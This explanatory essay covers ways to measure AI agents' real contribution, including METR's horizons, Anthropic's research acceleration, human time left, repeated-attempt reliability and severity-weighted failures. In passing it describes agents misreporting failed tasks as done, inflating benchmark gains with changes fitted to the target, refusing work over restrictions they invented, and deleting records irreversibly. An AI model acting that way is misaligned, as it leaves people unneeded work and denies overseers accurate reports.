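Amdahl's law is about time, and it assumes that the work is equally good whoever does it. The O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer introduced in 1993, instead multiplies the qualities of the steps. This makes them complementary: each is worth more when the others go well. For n steps with qualities q₁ to qₙ, each between 0 and 1, the quality of the whole is

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

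No factor is greater than 1, so Q can't exceed the quality of the weakest step. Raising the quality of step i by a small amount d raises Q by d × Q/qᵢ, which is largest where qᵢ is smallest.

If four steps of a project have a quality of 0.95 and the fifth has 0.4, the quality of the whole project is their product, 0.33. Making all four good steps perfect raises it only to 0.40, while improving the weak step from 0.4 to 0.6 raises it to 0.49.

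The same arithmetic applies to success rates if the outcomes are independent. If a project needs an agent to monitor a training run and write inference code, its success rates on the two tasks average 52%, but it succeeds at both only 20% of the time. Perfect monitoring would raise the joint rate only to 25%, while doubling the success rate on inference code would raise it to 40%.

OpenAI describes its research in much the same way. Its staff have to design improvements, write evaluations, build infrastructure, catch bugs and add the ideas that work to a main training run. A failure in any part can hold up the whole loop.

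The model's predictions are too low for a team whose members can fix the weak step. If an agent watches the training runs, a researcher has more time for inference code, so the agent can improve work that it can't do itself. Research also allows many attempts. A bad idea may waste only one experiment, whereas a bug in the main training run can ruin all the other work that went into it. The O-ring argument therefore fits a large training run better than the search for ideas.

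The step that agents do worst can also change. The researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment, and said people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

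### Naam's comparison with METR's horizons

Naam compared METR's time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google at an 80% success rate and found that METR's horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

Naam's comparison uses horizons reconstructed from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. METR did not measure these horizons. For the strongest model on September 1, the reconstruction gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

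The 12-minute figure is plausible given OpenAI's published success rates, which are 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fitting METR's type of curve to those rates, using the middle of each time band, gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR's November estimate for the best models, about a working week, is 18 times that 50% horizon. The gap is therefore smaller at 50% than at 80%, though a curve through two points can't give either horizon precisely.

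Naam's post answers three objections, one of which is that ECI might not be the ideal measure. A small error in an ECI score becomes a large error in hours, because horizons grow exponentially. But at METR's recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 equals about 18 months of progress, which would be a very large error.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the strongest model from any developer. It doesn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare the internal data with horizons for matching models.

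Third, some of the tasks may be impossible. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, and such requests shorten the measured horizon. Suppose a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible. OpenAI's two published rates would then mean that agents finish 58% and 44% of the possible tasks, and the 80% horizon for those tasks would be about 44 minutes. That is nearly three times as long as before, but far short of 33 times.

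The two sets of human times may also measure different things. METR times experts who are new to a project, and they can take 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who already knows the code, 12 minutes at OpenAI could correspond to between 1 and 3.6 hours on METR's scale, and the ratio of 33 would shrink to between 2 and 7. METR's horizons could then be roughly right for the tasks METR uses. OpenAI's rates would still be the better guide to how much work its researchers can hand over, because the rates come from that work.

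### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Success rates and running time don't measure whether research as a whole is going faster. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic by looking at how quickly the company's models improve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free for the work.

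Using Anthropic's own version of ECI, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

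This is closer to what people want to know than a count of agent workdays, because wasted running time doesn't raise a model's score. But scores can rise faster for reasons other than AI assistance, such as more computing power. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain. It had no comparable company without AI as a control. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, unlike much research.

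Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes measuring AI's contribution more directly, by tracking how much AI research AI itself performs. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, weighted by human working time, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" a task means doing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the part Claude leaves unfinished counts as AI work too. Ratings by Claude also go into the figure.

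If Claude sped up only that 26% of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of 1.35, even if Claude did its part instantly. METR's central estimate is higher. Both can be right if Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, or if much of the acceleration came from other causes. METR's estimate also covers a longer period than the August figure.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

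pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computers, doing research two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

The formula predicts a larger gain from extra labour than Amdahl's law does. Under the formula, a hundred times as much labour makes research ten times as fast on the same computers. Under Amdahl's law, if half of a project consists of waiting for experiments that run no faster, speeding up the other half a hundredfold doesn't quite double the pace. Which is more accurate depends on whether better or more plentiful labour can make up for scarce experiments, for example by choosing more informative ones.

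METR's public report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), can't settle this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

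Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how much of the research still depends on slow experiments or on people.

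## Measures that count what is left over

Most organisations that use agents need to know how much work an agent will leave for their staff and whether any of its mistakes will be hard to undo. The share of a task an agent completes alone is a poor guide to both, and the unaided completion rate can mislead too. These organisations don't need to know how much agents speed up research as a whole.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks. Every task has 20 steps and would take a person 10 hours. Agent A does all but one step of each task, always the same one, which takes a person 30 minutes. Agent B finishes 90 tasks and fails the other 10 entirely, but reports all 100 as done, so a person has to check every task, at 15 minutes each, to find the failures.

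| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share by steps | 95% | 90% |
| Unaided completion rate | 0% | 90% |
| Time to finish or redo the work | 50 hours | 100 hours |
| Time to check the work | none | 25 hours |
| Human time left | 50 hours | 125 hours |

A never finishes a task, but it leaves people less than half as much work as B. The share by steps happens to rank the two correctly here. If A's missing step took 3 hours, its share would still be 95%, but it would leave 300 hours of work.

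The comparison favors A because it assumes that A's other 19 steps are right and that a person can pick up each task immediately. If someone needs 45 minutes to get familiar with a task before doing the missing step, A also leaves 125 hours of work.

### Human time left

Human time left is the time a person must still spend checking, repairing and finishing the system's work. If a person checks every result, the average per task is

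human time left = c + (1 − w) × r

where c is the time to check a result, w is the chance that it is usable, and r is the time to repair or redo one that isn't. For B, this is 0.25 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.25 hours.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) estimated these times for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and assessing a model's attempt took 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced its attempts about 90 times as fast as the experts, and graders preferred its work 39% of the time. An expert who checked each attempt and redid the other 61% from scratch would need about 360 minutes per task on average, only 1.12 times as fast as working without GPT-5.

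Using a model this way saves time only if the time spent checking its output is less than its win rate multiplied by the time an expert needs to do the task. With 109 minutes of checking and 404 minutes of work, the win rate has to be at least 27%. The older GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so experts would have been slower with it than without it.

The result depends heavily on what counts as usable. Other experts rated the GPT-5 attempts that had lost to the human version, and most often called them acceptable but worse. They rated only about 29% of these attempts as bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only those, GPT-5 would make the work about 2.2 times as fast, and checking would take more than half of the remaining human time.

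People can also repair a flawed attempt instead of starting again. For METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real jobs from two open-source software projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts and found none that the projects could have added to their code without further work.

Repairs would take an estimated 42 minutes on average, compared with the 1.3 hours the maintainers had spent on the original jobs. Four of the 15 attempts passed the tests but still needed about 26 minutes of repairs each. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had documentation problems.

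The agent looked useless judged by its merge rate of 0%, while the pass rate of 38% made it look better than it was. It had done perhaps half of the work, before counting the time needed to check the agent's code. This figure is rough because METR's staff made the repair estimates themselves and both projects have unusually high standards.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 code changes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have merged only about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

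That estimate allows for the reviewers' inconsistency. They also reviewed human-written changes that their projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers often write a test to confirm one fix, so it can reject other valid ones. METR looked for this and found it in only 1 of 27 problems. METR's results don't rule out that the models could have produced mergeable code, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

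Measuring human time left takes a lot of work because someone has to time people doing real work. A company can lower the figure by checking less. If B's employer skipped the checks and nobody noticed the ten failures, the human time left would appear to be zero. An audit of unchecked work, like the audits of uninterrupted Claude Code sessions, would expose this. The company can also leave out the time of other people, such as the firefighters who moved Waymo's cars.

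### METR's expenditure horizon

Some work is never finished. A program can always be a little faster, so any pass mark is arbitrary and there is no fixed amount of remaining work to time. In July 2026 METR proposed a continuous measure for such work, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value at smaller budgets and the person at larger ones.

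METR tried this kind of measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. It used interviews with contestants and an AI model's estimates to calculate that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave each agent a budget of up to $10,000, including the cost of its experiments.

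Agents tend to find the cheap improvements early and then slow down, while METR assumes that people keep making improvements at a steady cost. The horizon is the point where the agent's curve crosses the human one. Claude Opus 4.8's horizon was $3,300. At that point it had gained about 1.3%, as much as $3,300 of human work would buy. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran their programs.

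All six models METR tested would have failed with a pass mark of 2%. A continuous score separates them, and METR argues that such a score can detect differences with fewer runs.

The dollar figures depend on the assumed price of human work. If a 1% gain cost people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and GPT-5.5 would move slightly ahead of it with $160. If the same gain cost $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400. METR acknowledges that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

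Agents can inflate the score with fragile changes. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both made some that worked only because they fitted the contest's exact target. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's total gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. A developer could also inflate the score by training its model on the contest beforehand. Once agents beat people at every budget, the curves never cross, so there is no horizon to report.

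### Success in every attempt

B's completion rate of 90% could mean that it always fails the same 10 tasks, or that it has a 10% chance of failing each task. As with METR's success rates, the difference affects how much of its work someone has to check.

Repeating the tasks shows whether an agent always fails the same ones or fails at random. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) defines pass^k as the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k for that task is pᵏ. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. If B always fails the same 10% of tasks and completes the rest, its score for eight attempts is 90%. If B has a 10% chance of failing on every attempt at every task, its score is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

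Real agents fall between these extremes. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o completed 61% of customer service tasks on a single attempt and 25% in all eight attempts. If it had had an independent 61% chance on every task, it would have completed only 2% in all eight, so it must have been reliable on some tasks. Agents can also fail consistently. In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AI personal assistants and found that 64.8% of failures were on tasks that the same system failed in all three runs.

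A team at Princeton University has developed a broader set of measures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

- Consistency is how similar an agent's results, actions and costs are when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how much of its success rate survives when tools fail, data formats change or the user rewords the request.
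- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules such as "don't delete data", and how much harm this does.

They ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks and found that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. In their view, a 90% success rate can be good enough for an assistant, but not for a system working without supervision if nobody can predict which tasks it will fail. B has this problem if its failures are random.

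Predictability could save B's employer the most time. If B gave low confidence ratings to the ten tasks it failed and high ones to the other 90, nobody would need to check those 90, and most of the 25 hours of checking would disappear. A rating of 90% on every task would be accurate on average but wouldn't help anyone find the failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' ratings had become more accurate on average. The models had also become better at telling their successes from their failures on customer service tasks, but not on a benchmark of general research questions.

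Their consistency score also shows why reliability measures should be reported with a success rate. For each task, the score is (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so A scores 1 even though it never finishes a task. B scores 1 if it always fails the same tasks and 0.64 if its failures are random.

Using only five attempts also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with an even chance of success on every attempt should score zero, but its average score over five attempts would be 0.2, because chance makes the split between successes and failures uneven. More attempts reduce this error but make the test more expensive.

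### Interventions weighted by severity

An intervention rate counts a harmless takeover and a prevented crash equally. A severity weight is a factor that makes a failure count in proportion to the harm it does or would have done. The weighted rate is

severity-weighted rate = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / exposure

where wᵢ is the weight of intervention i and exposure is the number of miles, hours, steps or tasks.

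Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, show what information the weights require. They drove a self-driving van for 236 km around a suburban route, and people took over 30 times, or once every 7.9 km. An expert reviewed the recorded data and sorted the takeovers into five classes. In the most serious class, the van would probably have crashed. The other classes were errors it would probably have recovered from, traffic violations that posed no danger, safe stops it couldn't get out of, and takeovers that weren't needed.

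Six of the 30 takeovers came from an overcautious driver rather than a fault in the van, and giving those a weight of zero lowers the rate to one every 9.8 km. Faults of the same kind can also deserve very different weights. Three other takeovers came from failures in the link between the software and the van's controls. Two happened while the van was steering, and it nearly hit the edge of the road. The third left it stuck at a traffic light.

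Templeton suggests a similar scheme in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, which would classify takeovers by what a simulation predicts would have happened without them, as in Waymo's replays. He also warns that companies may manipulate any such measure, or take risks to improve their score. A company that grades its own takeovers can describe a dangerous error as one the car would have recovered from, and outside reviewers would need access to the recorded data to catch it.

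For software agents, what often matters most is whether anyone can undo the damage. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent's actions by whether they are reversible, whether they affect anyone besides the user, and whether they give someone new access. Writing a draft is reversible because the user can discard it, but deleting data from a system that keeps no earlier versions is not.

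Suppose one of B's ten failures deleted customer records that had no backup. If nobody can redo that task, the human time B leaves falls from 125 hours to 115, so the measure improves because the damage is permanent. The measure is sensible only if someone assigns a value to the loss. If the company has to spend 2,000 hours rebuilding the records from other sources, B leaves 2,115 hours of work, more than twice what the 100 tasks would have taken without B.

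Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time saved leave out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts, or nearly 2% of all its attempts, as catastrophic, for reasons such as a wrong diagnosis or advice that would cause physical harm.

Severity weights can also hide an irreversible failure. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice from AI, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. If A's missing steps count as mild, B's ordinary failures as moderate and the deleted records as severe, A scores 100 and B scores 96 (9 × 8 + 24). B's lower total makes it look slightly better, even though only B destroyed anything.

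Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate requirement, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

### Subtasks weighted by importance

Khanal and colleagues' Graceful Degradation Score (GDS) is a form of weighted partial credit, like the reward in Li and colleagues' terminal benchmark, except that each subtask earns either its full weight or nothing. The weights wᵢ add up to 1:

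GDS = sum of wᵢ over the subtasks completed correctly

With equal weights, this is the progress rate for one task. In one task, an agent has to fix a program that sends too many requests to a database. Finding the cause is worth 0.25, fixing it 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20.

Like other partial-credit scores, this one distinguishes between agents that all fail the task, but an agent that fixed the program and passed the tests while corrupting the data would score 0.80.

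FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, deals with this problem by making some requirements compulsory. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each code change gets a weighted score for qualities such as correct behaviour and tidy style, but failing any of these compulsory requirements, called "blockers", reduces the score to zero. If keeping the data intact were a blocker, the faulty database fix would score 0 instead of 0.80.

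Good weights take a lot of expert time. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* puts the effort at 40 hours per task. At that rate, the 150 tasks in version 1.1 would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. A benchmark built with less expert time is easier to game, because its designers may give the easy parts too much weight.

### The worst type of task

An average success rate can hide a type of work that the agent usually fails, as complex inference code was at OpenAI. The remedy is to calculate the rate for each type and publish the lowest one next to the average:

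worst-type rate = the lowest value of (tasks finished / tasks attempted) over all types

Even when assistants had found the relevant facts and understood the problem in time, their success in Zhang and colleagues' study varied widely by type of case. They resolved 90.7% of cases in which an expected event hadn't happened, such as a payment that never arrived, but only 60.2% of those that required facts from different days. The first kind usually needed a single request to the right institution, while the second also needed confirmation and a further action.

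Two assistants with almost the same average can also be good at different things. Fable completed 208 of 576 tasks and Qwen completed 206, but their results differed on 150 tasks. Fable more often lacked information it needed, while Qwen more often refused to act because of a restriction it had invented.

The types should also account for length. Khanal and colleagues tested ten models on software, web research and document processing. On tasks that take a person up to five minutes, the models did best at software, averaging a GDS of 0.90, and worst at documents, averaging 0.74. On tasks of two hours or more, the order was reversed, with 0.44 for software and 0.71 for documents. Princeton University's *Key Findings* similarly warns that an agent's reliability on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

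Suppose that 20 of B's 100 tasks involve merging spreadsheets, and that seven of its ten failures are among them. B then succeeds on 65% of the spreadsheet tasks and 96% of the others. Checking B's spreadsheet work and redoing the seven failures takes 75 hours, whereas giving all 20 tasks back to people would take 200. B is therefore still worth using for its worst type of task, as long as its mistakes are reversible and the checks catch them.

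A developer can hide an agent's poor results on one type of task by combining it with a type the agent does well on, so someone should define the types before seeing the results. Dividing the tasks too finely can make the agent look weak on a type by chance. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, and an evaluator splits 100 tasks into ten types of ten, there is a 52% chance that at least one type will score 70% or lower.

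### Weights, rare failures and scales

One objection to these measures is that their weights are judgments. Ten mild harms count for less than half as much as one severe harm under the 1:8:24 weights in *First, do NOHARM*, but two and a half times as much under Rabanser and colleagues' weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

*First, do NOHARM* chose its weights by searching for a set that kept the ranking of models stable. That makes the ranking less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

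Even reasonable weights can give a misleading result if the formula that combines them is wrong. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives a tool that only reads internal data a weight of 0.5, and a tool that makes irreversible changes, such as a bank transfer, a weight of 5. If an evaluator adds up the weights, an agent with 11 read-only tools looks riskier, at 5.5, than an agent whose only tool transfers money, at 5. The paper uses a score with an upper limit instead of a sum.

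The best answer is to publish the number of failures at each level of severity, so that readers can apply their own weights and see whether a ranking depends on them. With weights of 1 for a missing step and 8 for a failed task, B ranks ahead of A only if the deleted records have a weight below 28, so readers who give them a higher weight should prefer A.

Rare failures are harder to measure. B's one irreversible failure in 100 tasks is consistent with a true rate from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18. A had none, but by the rule of three its rate could still be as high as 3%, so the test doesn't show that A is safer. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes irreversible damage in fewer than one task in 1,000, an evaluator would need about 3,000 tasks with no such damage. Checking them at 15 minutes each would take 750 hours.

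Evaluators can learn sooner from milder events. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends reporting near misses, unauthorised actions and successful attempts to undo an action, all of which should be more common than disasters. But a fall in minor events doesn't guarantee a fall in serious ones. Cruise's disengagements fell sharply in 2017, yet in some months its cars had more crashes than disengagements. Limiting what the agent can do is often safer. If B had been able to archive customer records but not delete them, its employer wouldn't have needed to know how often it would delete them by mistake.

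A third objection is that AI capability has no agreed unit. A rise from 50% to 60% on a test may be a bigger or smaller advance than a rise from 80% to 90%, and a horizon of $3,300 doesn't make a model ten times as capable as one with a horizon of $330. Human time left has the same problem. Teaching A the single step it lacks would cut the remaining work from 50 hours to zero and raise its completion rate from 0% to 100%.

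This is a good reason not to treat any of these figures as a general measure of capability. It matters less to someone deciding whether to use an agent, because hours and money have fixed units. Fifty hours of work costs an employer half as much as 100 hours of the same work, whatever the difference implies about the agent's capability.

### A reporting template

A developer could report the results of a test in a short table. This one is for B, including the deleted records.

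| What to report | Entry for agent B |
|---|---|
| Tasks, and who chose them | 100 tasks of about 10 hours each, chosen by the employer before the test |
| Whole tasks finished correctly without help | 90 of 100 (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%) |
| Human time left | 115 of 1,000 hours: 25 for checking and 90 for redoing work, not counting the lost records |
| Failures the agent reported itself | 0 of 10 |
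| Tasks finished in every repeated attempt | Unknown, because B attempted each task once |
| Worst type of task | Merging spreadsheets: 13 of 20 (41% to 85%) |
| Failures by severity | 9 that people could redo, 1 irreversible |
| Irreversible failures | Customer records deleted without a backup; true rate between 0.03% and 5.4% |
| Who checked the results, and how | The employer's staff, 15 minutes per task |

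The share of steps can go in the table too, as long as it isn't the only figure. Most of the other entries come from the 25 hours of checking that B's employer has to do anyway. Repeated attempts would add the most work, since five attempts at every task would raise the checking time to 125 hours. An employer could start by repeating only the spreadsheet tasks, which would take another 20 hours of checking and show whether B always fails the same ones.
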